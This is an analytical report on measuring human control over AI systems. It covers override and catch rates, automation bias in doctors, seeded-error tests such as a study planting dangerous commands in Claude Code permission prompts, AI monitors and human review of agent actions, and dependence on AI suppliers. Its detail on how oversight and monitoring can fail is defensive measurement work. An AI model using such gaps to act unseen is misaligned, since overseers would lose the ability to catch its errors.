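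The inventory has no field for how many decisions a system makes or how often a person decides instead, so no one can use it to calculate the share of decisions that are automated. It is also difficult to follow a single system over time, because an agency can drop a retired use after reporting the retirement once, and some agencies do not give their entries identifiers that link one year to the next. Agencies also do not always supply the information OMB asks for. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about managing risk. An earlier review by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, recommended that 15 agencies complete or correct their inventories.

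The inventory is a good example of what happens when officials must say whether software decided something. In 2024, agencies had to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. For 2025, the Trump administration narrowed this to systems that serve as "the principal basis" for them. Brookings traced about 200 flagged uses from one year to the next. Of these, 85% kept their label, but 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies put another 110 uses in a new category for systems presumed to be high-impact but judged not to be.

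Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it can be really hard to tell whether an AI system is the principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the decision-making process. The second test would make a better indicator, because two officials looking at the same system would agree more often. But it would also count many harmless tools, so it could only work alongside a measure of how much influence each tool has.

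### What AI developers count

AI developers calculate and publish figures about themselves that are easy to mistake for automation shares. Google reports how much of its new code AI writes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports how much of its merged code Claude wrote and how much of its AI research Claude "leads".

AI's share of a firm's code depends on whether the firm counts lines when they are written or when they are merged, meaning accepted into the product. Suppose that in one week AI drafts 10,000 lines and the firm's engineers write 2,000. The engineers discard 6,000 of the AI's lines and merge the rest along with their own. AI wrote 83% of the lines produced that week and 67% of the lines merged. Two firms that did the same work could therefore publish different percentages.

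Neither figure measures who made the decisions, as the two programmers who had AI write all their code illustrate. A firm with a lower share of AI-written code can even have less control over its product. A firm that has AI write half its code and merges that half unread has less control than one where AI writes everything and engineers read every change.

The share of research that Claude "leads" comes closer to measuring who decides, but like "principal basis" it depends on a judgement. Someone has to determine what counts as one piece of research work and who led it. A different rater or different instructions could change the figure a lot even if the laboratory worked as before. Comparing Google's figure with either of Anthropic's therefore cannot show which company has delegated more.

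Anthropic's Economic Index covers people who use Claude, rather than Anthropic's own staff. It separates automation, in which people hand a task over, from augmentation, in which they work on it with the AI. These categories describe how a conversation went, but control also depends on what the person does next. Someone who asks for a finished letter, reads it and throws it away has automated the task but kept the decision. Someone who discusses a job offer with Claude for an hour and then does what it recommends counts as augmented. A high augmentation figure is therefore limited reassurance that people are keeping control.

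### Applying the four tests

The automation share is worst at distinguishing a loss of control from help. TikTok's 91% may be good for its users, since a filter that removes a violent video within seconds spares them from seeing it and moderators from watching it. A low share also doesn't rule out a loss of control, as in the ministry whose officials read only one model's summaries.

The share also doesn't show whether people could resume the work. The European reports help with this, because platforms must state how many people moderate content in each language. If a platform's automation share for Estonian posts rose while its number of Estonian-speaking moderators fell to zero, that would be a much clearer warning than either change alone.

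Comparisons between countries would have a weaker basis than comparisons between the European platforms, which file under one law, on one form, with one regulator. Even so, several of those platforms contradicted their own reports. Trujillo and colleagues conclude that formal harmonisation is not enough without continuous validation, practical guidance and enforcement. Following one office over time is safer, provided that the office keeps its definitions fixed or recalculates earlier years when it changes them. NASA's jump from 18 uses to 425 shows how misleading a count can be when an office does neither.

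An office can lower its share of decisions made without a person by having someone click "approve" on each one, but timestamps make this harder. Trujillo and colleagues found it implausible that people had handled practically all of X's cases on the day of posting without any automation. If an office logged when a reviewer opened a file and when she decided, inspectors could spot approvals that took two seconds. Reviewers could learn to leave files open for longer, so inspectors would also need to know how often a reviewer changes the software's answer.

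## How often people overrule AI, and what that shows

The override rate is the fraction of human-reviewed AI outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects. An office can easily calculate it by comparing the software's proposals with the final decisions. The rate also seems directly relevant to the sceptics' claim that people who supervise AI still decide what happens. Suppose the assessors in the invented tax office altered one proposal in ten when the software was new and, two years later, one in fifty. They might have stopped paying attention, or the software might have improved.

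### Better software or careless reviewers

Three quantities determine the override rate. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, h the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly rejects. The override rate r is then

r = e·h + (1 − e)·f

where e·h counts the errors she catches and (1 − e)·f counts the correct outputs she throws out.

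Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reviewer catches 90% of its errors and rejects 1% of its correct outputs. She overrides 9.9% of all outputs. If a new version cuts the error rate to 1% and she works exactly as before, her override rate falls to about 1.9%. If instead the software stays the same and she grows careless, catching only 15% of the errors and rejecting 0.4% of the correct outputs, her override rate also falls to about 1.9%.

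| Per 10,000 cases | AI errors | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9.9% | 100 |
| Better software, same reviewer | 100 | 90 | 99 | 1.9% | 10 |
| Same software, careless reviewer | 1,000 | 150 | 36 | 1.9% | 850 |

Uncaught errors make up 8.5% of all decisions with the careless reviewer and 0.1% with the better software. A statistics office that published only the override rate would report the same decline in both cases.

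With better software, the reviewer rejects more correct outputs (99) than wrong ones (90). If every wrongly rejected output becomes a wrong decision, the office makes 109 mistakes with her and 100 without her. Review reduces mistakes only while e·h is larger than (1 − e)·f, so a reviewer who reduced mistakes overall when the software was poor can increase them once it improves, even if she reviews exactly as before. This is a fair argument for taking people out of routine cases, but it treats all mistakes as equal and ignores the value of having someone there when the error rate jumps, for instance after a change in the law.

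The override rate (r) becomes more useful once the office knows the AI's error rate (e). Each caught error requires an override, so uncaught errors must make up at least e − r of all decisions. For the careless reviewer, that minimum is 10% − 1.9%, or about 8.1%, close to the true 8.5%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software that generative models build and test, makes the same comparison. It concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing, even if the process document says otherwise.

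To measure the error rate, skilled people have to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer. Successful appeals are easier to track, but they undercount errors. As *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, people may not appeal if they don't know the procedure or fear that complaining will hurt them.

The same paper warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well. Suppose a ministry orders its reviewers to override at least one proposal in ten, and tired reviewers comply by rejecting 10% at random. Their override rate is almost exactly the careful reviewer's. But if the software is wrong 10% of the time, 9% of all decisions are uncaught errors and another 9% are correct proposals that were rejected.

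### What doctors do when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The best measurements now come from medicine, where experimenters deliberately give doctors wrong advice and count how many follow it. These experiments measure h almost directly.

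The review considers a study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest of these experiments. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

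If these radiologists had been office reviewers, they would have let through more than half of the AI's errors. The figure in real hospitals could be quite different, because the AI product was fictional and the experimenters chose its error rate of 30% after a perfect start.

Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference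 was 14 percentage points.

The comparison group received the unaltered recommendations, so the 14 points measure the gap between doctors given good advice and doctors given partly bad advice. They do not show that the doctors would have done better without AI. The average over all six cases also does not show how the doctors did on the three with errors, which is the figure an overseer would want.

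Showing reasons for the AI's answer may not help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

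Doctors can also err by ignoring good advice, which raises f. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that *AI Consilium* also describes, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well alone. Presumably some doctors rejected answers they should have accepted. Reviews published in 2026 find that clinicians with AI do better on average than clinicians without it on several measures of diagnosis. AI can therefore help overall despite automation bias, and an indicator that counted every accepted recommendation as a loss of human control would be wrong most of the time.

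Reviewers may not notice their own decline. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians diagnosing autism were right 62.5% of the time when a decision aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to be more confident with the aid, though the difference was borderline (p = .058), and their confidence did not depend on whether the aid was right. Asking reviewers whether they feel in charge would therefore have missed the drop in accuracy.

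Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot in real consultations, which looked for signs that physicians were adopting its assessments. A classifier could barely tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and the two sets did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. But the trial included no planted errors, and if the chatbot was usually right, or usually agreed with the physicians, the notes would look alike whether or not the physicians were checking it.

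Skill probably matters more than any warning. The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions with 20 residents, more training was also strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), though the sample was too small for the exact figure to be reliable. An office could therefore catch a smaller share of errors after its senior reviewers retire, even if its software and rules stay the same.

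Public administration has less of this evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were shown a risk score when making decisions. It did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions, because they anchored on the score.

Planners have to assume a correction rate where none has been measured. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a scheme in which AI flags likely errors in American food-assistance payments and people correct them. It assumes that reviewers successfully correct 80% of the real errors flagged. If reviewers check only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target when they correct 60% of those errors, and 21 do when they correct all of them. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raises those numbers to 24 and 27,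 since people can then find errors that the AI missed.

### Planting errors on purpose

An office can measure its catch rate with seeded-error tests instead of assuming it. Airports have long run such tests on baggage screeners, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

A tax office could start with past software errors that someone later found. Inspectors would rebuild them as fictional returns, each with a wrong proposal attached, and add them to the normal queue at random times. Reviewers would know that the office runs such tests but not which returns are fictional. When a reviewer finished a fictional return, the system would record her decision and the time she took, then remove the return before it could affect any taxpayer.

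Anthropic ran a large-scale version of this. Its programming agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked the user's permission before taking an action such as running a command. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a special test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it ran nothing dangerous.

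Only 143 testers (13.6%, plus or minus about two percentage points) refused the planted command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw one planted command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Still, declining attention over a long run of harmless requests is a natural explanation.

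Anthropic published the result to justify replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to want a low number. The testers were also working on other people's code and had little to lose. Programmers protecting their own company's database would probably do better, but the study doesn't show how much better.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This could be because users are careless or because nearly all requests are safe, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of them probably are. The same users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans. People seem to examine the overall plan more closely than the individual steps, so a single override rate for both would mostly reflect how many requests of each kind there were. About a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, so the 97% figure excludes the least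 supervised work.

A hundred planted errors are enough to expose a serious failure. The usual 95% margin of error for a catch rate h measured on n planted errors is 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n). If reviewers catch 90 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 84% and 96%, and if they catch 15, it is probably between 8% and 22%. These ranges are far enough apart to distinguish the careful reviewer in the earlier example from the careless one.

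A slow decline is harder to detect. An office would need nearly 700 planted errors in each of two yearly tests to detect a fall from 90% to 85% with reasonable reliability. The formula also treats every planted error as independent. If the hundred errors go to only five reviewers, one careless person can shift the result by a fifth, and the office learns little about the rest of its staff.

If a review takes 15 minutes, checking 100 planted cases takes only 25 hours. Building believable cases takes more work, because errors that look artificial are easier to spot and inflate reviewers' scores. If the software is wrong in 1% of 10,000 cases and inspectors add 100 planted errors, reviewers see errors about twice as often and will probably look harder. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting faults partly because this keeps reviewers in practice. But it also means that an office will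 score better during a test than it performs in the months without one.

The tests also involve deceiving staff. Telling everyone that tests take place answers most of that objection, and the rest depends on how managers use the results. If they punish individuals, reviewers will look for planted cases and neglect real ones, or reject anything unusual. Publishing one result for the whole office, rather than for each reviewer, removes some of that pressure and still gives a national statistician the data she needs.

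### When reviewers see the error and let it through

One objection to seeded-error tests, raised in a reply to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, is that a reviewer may notice a mistake but keep quiet for fear of liability. She may also keep quiet to save effort, if overriding the software requires a written justification and approving its output takes one click.

The objection is partly right, because a test that records only the final decision would count the frightened reviewer and the inattentive one as the same failure. The office could separate them by asking reviewers afterwards, anonymously, whether they had seen anything wrong. If 80% noticed the error and only 30% changed the decision, more training will not help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists the authority to override among five design principles for oversight, and specifies that overriding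 must not harm people's careers where managers measure staff by how many cases they finish. Even so, inspectors cannot easily reproduce pressure on reviewers in a test, since no minister is waiting for the result of a fictional tax return.

Delays in correcting AI are easier to measure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies publish how long it takes from an AI agent's action until people mitigate it, with separate times for an AI monitor to flag the action, a person to review the flag, and someone to fix the problem. A public office could publish the same figures. If software wrongly stops a benefit, a reviewer notices the next day and payments resume nine weeks later, the error counts as a success in the catch rate, but the claimant may have lost her home.

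The paper also proposes that companies publish the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Suppose monitors flag 90% of planted flaws and reviewers act on 80% of those flags. The reviewers' score is 80%, but 28% of the flaws get through. The difference can be very large where people see little of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* puts the share of AI agent activity that reaches dedicated human safety review at less than 0.01%, so an override rate calculated from those reviews would cover fewer than one action in 10,000.

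Real defects can supplement planted ones, with the advantage that no inspector had to think them up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record, for each output that AI produced, whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, which defects were found, how severe they were, and whether they were found during review, before release or only afterwards. If reviewers found 40 defects and customers later found ten more, the reviewers caught at most 80%, because some defects never come to light.

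Sometimes the right response to an error is to fix or withdraw the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of hiring software that transcribes interviews less accurately for some applicants, and so evaluates them badly. The reviewer handling an application can ignore the evaluation and make their own judgement, while staff who oversee the whole system can switch the evaluation off. If a reviewer corrects the same fault a hundred times and nobody switches the evaluation off, the reviewer's override and catch rates are high, but the organisation has not regained control of the software.

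A reviewer also cannot override an option she never saw. The finance minister who picked one of three proposals overruled nobody, and an override rate for her would be meaningless. Inspectors could test for this too, by removing an obviously good option from a list and seeing whether anyone asks for it.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Override rates suit cases where an AI proposes something and a person then accepts or refuses it. AI agents do not fit that pattern well, because a user can let one run and step in only when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how Claude Code users' oversight changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often,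 in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

Someone who tracked only approvals would conclude that experienced users were giving up control, but tracking only interruptions would lead to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to monitoring, and holds that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. This interpretation is plausible and fits the view that skilled supervisors concentrate on what is important.

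Other explanations also fit the data. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed new users toward approving everything. People who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who stopped after ten.

Only some interruptions are corrections. In a sample of 500,000, about 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to go on alone. Claude itself classified the reasons. So if people interrupt 9% of turns, they may be correcting the agent in only about 3% of turns.

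Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Together these figures suggest that the software improved, as in the second row of the table above. But Claude again judged which tasks had succeeded, so an outside statistician would want people to check a sample of its judgments.

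Agents are also unusually easy to supervise in software, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the change to be slower, or to take another form, where checking the work needs as much expertise as doing it. Tax rulings and diagnoses are closer to that kind of work. On Anthropic's public interface, 67% of the agent's actions on the most complex tasks had some form of human involvement, against 87% on the simplest. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

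Most organisations still supervise their AI agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. Of those systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. A country could collect a baseline of how people supervise agents while such supervision is still common.

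### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some biometric identification systems, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the systems operate, and keep their logs for at least six months.

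Neither article requires anyone to report an override rate or a catch rate, or to show that an overseer has ever changed an outcome. An office could give trained reviewers full authority and a stop button, and they could approve everything without any reported figure revealing it. The logs could supply some of the missing data, but six months of logs would cover little of a process that might take ten years.

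Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, criticised rules of this kind in his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argued that people mostly cannot do what such policies require, so the policies make faulty tools look acceptable by making a human appear to be in charge. He would make agencies produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit it to democratic review, before they adopt a tool. The medical trials since then support his doubts about reviewers, but their results vary so much with reviewers' experience that testing each office is more useful than a general verdict on human oversight.

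The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI identified a similar gap in July 2026. It found that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement with concrete expectations for intervention, reversibility and accountability, even as AI agents increasingly direct other agents. It also found that having a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. People should instead take the tasks that involve high uncertainty, a lot of context or ethical judgement, and those that no machine can yet check.

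That advice is sensible, but it would make override rates harder to compare. Reviewers who saw only the difficult cases would overrule the software much more often than equally good reviewers who checked every case from the same software. It is also hard to infer how much review an office needs from the quality of its software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

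A measurable requirement would therefore need four figures for each kind of decision: the share of cases that a person reviews, the software's error rate on a random sample of cases that people also decide without seeing its answer, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and the time taken to correct an error. An outside inspector would have to choose the planted errors, because an office that writes its own test can make it easy. Governments could agree on the method without agreeing on the right amount of automation, and a country whose reviewers caught nine errors in ten could automate far more than its neighbours without causing concern.

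*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds a test in which reviewers regularly look for planted faults without the AI's help. Reviewers who do well only with that help can still correct the AI's occasional mistakes, but they could not take over its work.

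## Whether critical services could run without AI

An off switch gives people control only if they can do without the system, and by the tenth year the officials in the invented tax office could not. Figures on use do not show this kind of dependence, so a statistician has to ask what would happen if an office lost its AI. The supplier's servers might go down for a day, the supplier might go bankrupt or triple its price, or a foreign government might forbid the sale. The office might also find a fault and want to stop the system, but if it cannot operate without the system, it has to keep using it despite the fault.

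### The parts of dependence

One part of the question is how long a service could keep running without AI. Suppose a benefits office receives N claims a day, its staff can decide M of them by hand, and payments become unacceptably late once the backlog reaches B claims. If M is smaller than N, the service fails after B / (N − M) days.

If an office receives 2,000 claims a day, has room for a backlog of 15,000, and has staff who can decide 1,900 a day by hand, it could run for 150 days without AI before the backlog filled. At 1,500 a day it would last 30 days, at 1,000 it would last 15, at 500 it would last 10, and with no manual capacity it would last seven and a half. Nearly all of the decline comes early. Losing the first 500 claims of daily manual capacity takes the office from coping indefinitely to failing within a month, but losing the last 500 shortens its survival by only two and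 a half days. A statistician who started measuring survival time late would therefore see an almost flat line and might conclude that nothing was changing.

The office may also have a fallback, another way of doing the work, which counts only if someone has tried it. The fallback can be people, older software or a second AI supplier, and these protect against different things. For example, a second supplier helps if the first goes bankrupt, but it doesn't preserve human skill.

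Switching suppliers takes time and money, and the time matters only relative to how long the service would last without the current supplier. If the office fails after ten days and a new supplier needs 90 days to take over, the fallback has to keep the service running for the other 80.

The skill that staff still have determines how many cases they could decide without AI, and how well. It should be measured separately because an office can keep its staff numbers but lose the skill, or keep a few very skilled people who could never handle the volume of cases.

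A single office cannot observe how concentrated the suppliers in its sector are, because that depends on whether other offices bought from the same company.

### Ten payment operators

A hypothetical country has ten payment operators, firms that move money between bank accounts. All ten use AI to screen payments for fraud and cannot release a payment without screening it. Eight buy the AI from the same supplier. Three have a tested manual fallback.

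| Figure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 100% | How many operators use AI? |
| No-fallback dependence | 70% | How many would stop if they lost their AI? |
| Exposure to one supplier | 80% | How many would lose their AI if the largest supplier failed? |

The table doesn't show how many operators would stop if the largest supplier failed, which is probably what a finance minister would most like to know. If all three operators with a fallback are among that supplier's eight customers, five operators would stop. If two of the three buy their AI elsewhere, seven would stop. A statistics office has to collect the figures operator by operator, because national totals don't show which operators both rely on the largest supplier and lack a fallback.

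The operators' sizes matter even more. Suppose one operator handles 55% of the country's payments and the other nine handle 5% each. The same three percentages are then consistent with very different outcomes. If the large operator has a tested fallback, the supplier's failure stops between 25% and 35% of payments. If the large operator is a customer without a fallback, the failure stops between 75% and 85%.

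The 80% could also be too low. The two remaining operators may buy from smaller companies that run their products on the same underlying model or in the same data centres. A failure in that model or those data centres would then affect all ten operators, even though their contracts name three different suppliers.

### What financial regulators collect

Finance has the most developed attempt to monitor whether critical services could run without AI, because regulators already worried that one technology company could bring down many banks at once. South Africa, as president of the G20, asked for the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The Board coordinates national financial authorities, but its decisions are not binding. It considers an AI service critical if the service's failure could significantly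 impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. The Board proposes indicators for several parts of this definition.

| Part of dependence | Indicators the Financial Stability Board proposes |
|---|---|
| Time until the service fails | None directly; it proposes registers of critical AI services |
| Tested fallback | None |
| Time and cost to switch | Estimates of both, the price and performance of rival services, and the number of competing suppliers |
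| Remaining human skill | None |
| Concentration | Critical services that rest on one supplier or closely connected ones, market shares, and exposure to particular countries |

The gaps are understandable, since the Board's concern is financial stability. From that point of view, a bank that swaps one AI supplier for another overnight is fine, even if none of its staff could do the work without AI. For human control, the two missing indicators on fallbacks and skill are probably the most important in the table.

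Regulators have made limited progress with the rest. The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on adoption, mostly through surveys of firms. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. A few assessed how critical the AI services were, generally by asking the firms. The Board found little evidence that anyone examined in depth how easily firms could replace those services.

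British surveys give some of the best public figures. According to the Financial Stability Board, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that outside suppliers implemented 33% of AI uses in British finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18%. But firms rated only about 16% of the uses they got from outside as highly material. These ratings suggest that firms could have done without most of the AI they got from outside, though that may well have changed since 2024.

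The 33% figure is also less reliable than it looks. The Board notes that when firms buy a model and modify it, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own. A country's apparent dependence on outsiders could fall if more firms reported these models as their own.

High concentration is not always bad, either, because a large supplier may be more reliable than anything a small bank could build. Suppose the eight operators in the example each used a different small supplier and each lost its AI for five days a year, for a total of 40 operator-days. If they all used one excellent supplier that failed for one day a year, they would lose only eight operator-days, but all on the same day, when customers could not switch to another operator. The Board adds that a firm with too many suppliers may struggle to manage them, so a falling concentration figure could hide a new problem.

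Unplanned outages sometimes let researchers study what happens when AI is withdrawn. The Board cites a working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. This shows that enough investors were using the chatbot for its absence to show up in market data. It is weaker evidence that the markets depended on it, since they kept working during the outages.

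AI agents may make switching harder. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can move to another in an afternoon, but a replacement for an agent that reads customer records, moves money and updates accounts would need new permissions and tests for each of those systems. The Board expects that agents integrated with many business tools could increase firms' reliance on the agents' developers. A useful inventory would therefore list the systems each agent can access and whether it can change them or only read them.

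### Registers of suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with suppliers of information and communications technology (ICT). EU supervisors collected these registers and used them to identify the suppliers most critical to the financial sector, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

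In November 2025 the supervisors designated the first 19 critical providers, which now face direct European supervision. The supervisors considered how easily firms could replace a supplier, as well as concentration, importance to the system and the range of services, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the 19, along with data-centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms.

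The registers can already support a version of the 80% figure for technology in general, but they are a poor guide to AI. One contract with a cloud company might cover email, data storage and a language model that screens loan applications, and a list of contracts would not show which of these a bank could manage without. The Financial Stability Board found the same difficulty in regulators' general reporting on suppliers, which often contains information about AI that is hard to separate from the rest. A bank can also download a model for free and run it without a formal contract. The Board warns that such models still expose firms to risk from third parties, but a register of contracts is not designed to record them.

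Regulators could fix part of this by asking two more questions about each function: whether it uses AI, and what would happen within a day, a week and a month if the AI stopped. They would need to define the possible answers, because platforms interpreted undefined answers in the automation fields of Europe's database of moderation decisions however they liked. They would also need to define "stopped". A bank might say that lending would continue without AI and mean that it would approve a tenth of the usual loans.

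### Whether people keep the skill

Medicine has some of the most direct measurements of how working alongside AI affects professionals' skill. Budzyń and colleagues published the best-known study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They looked at colonoscopies, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

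The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations before the software was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, patients were not assigned at random, so the mix of patients or the season could have differed between the two periods, or detection rates could already have been falling. Doctors may also have chosen to use the software on the patients most likely to have growths, which would lower the detection rate in unassisted examinations without any loss of skill.

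A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

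| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. Afterwards, without it, their results were about the same as at the start, once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly in any phase.

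The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would make it easier to plan a fallback, provided that performance recovers before the service fails.

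The Norwegian result offers limited reassurance. Three of the six experienced doctors did worse at the end than at the start and three did better, and the confidence interval for the group is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%. The software also did not measurably help them while they had it, perhaps because some of them disliked it. People who get no help from a tool have little reason to lose skill by using it, so the trial is not a strong test of what happens to people who rely on one.

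Neither study could detect what happened in the tax office, where most assessors retired still knowing how to assess and the training college closed. Evidence on learners is more relevant to that case. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test. Another group used a tutoring version that gave hints and guided them step by step. They did 127% better in practice, and this version reduced the later harm.

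AI software can keep people from learning a skill or help them practise it, depending on its design. An office could find out which is happening by having a sample of staff work through old cases without AI every year, and reporting the results separately for people hired before and after the software was introduced. If the newer group scored much lower, the office would have years of warning before the older group retired.

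### Countries that depend on foreign models

A country can be in the same position as one of the ten payment operators. The UN Panel reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Most countries therefore depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt.

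The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that a country relying on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and fit with local conditions. This can cause harm even if no provider withdraws access. Current models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text, and developers' safeguards may not anticipate local patterns of misuse, such as the Panel's example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money platforms in local languages.

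A model's nationality is a crude measure of this dependence. Suppose two countries both run 90% of their public services on foreign-made models. One reaches them over the internet through the developers' own servers. The other has downloaded open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can copy, and runs them in its own data centres. If the developers' governments cut both countries off, the first immediately loses the AI behind those services. The second keeps its models running, though it gets no updates and will eventually need new chips. A third country that runs a domestic model on a foreign company's cloud could lose it within an hour.

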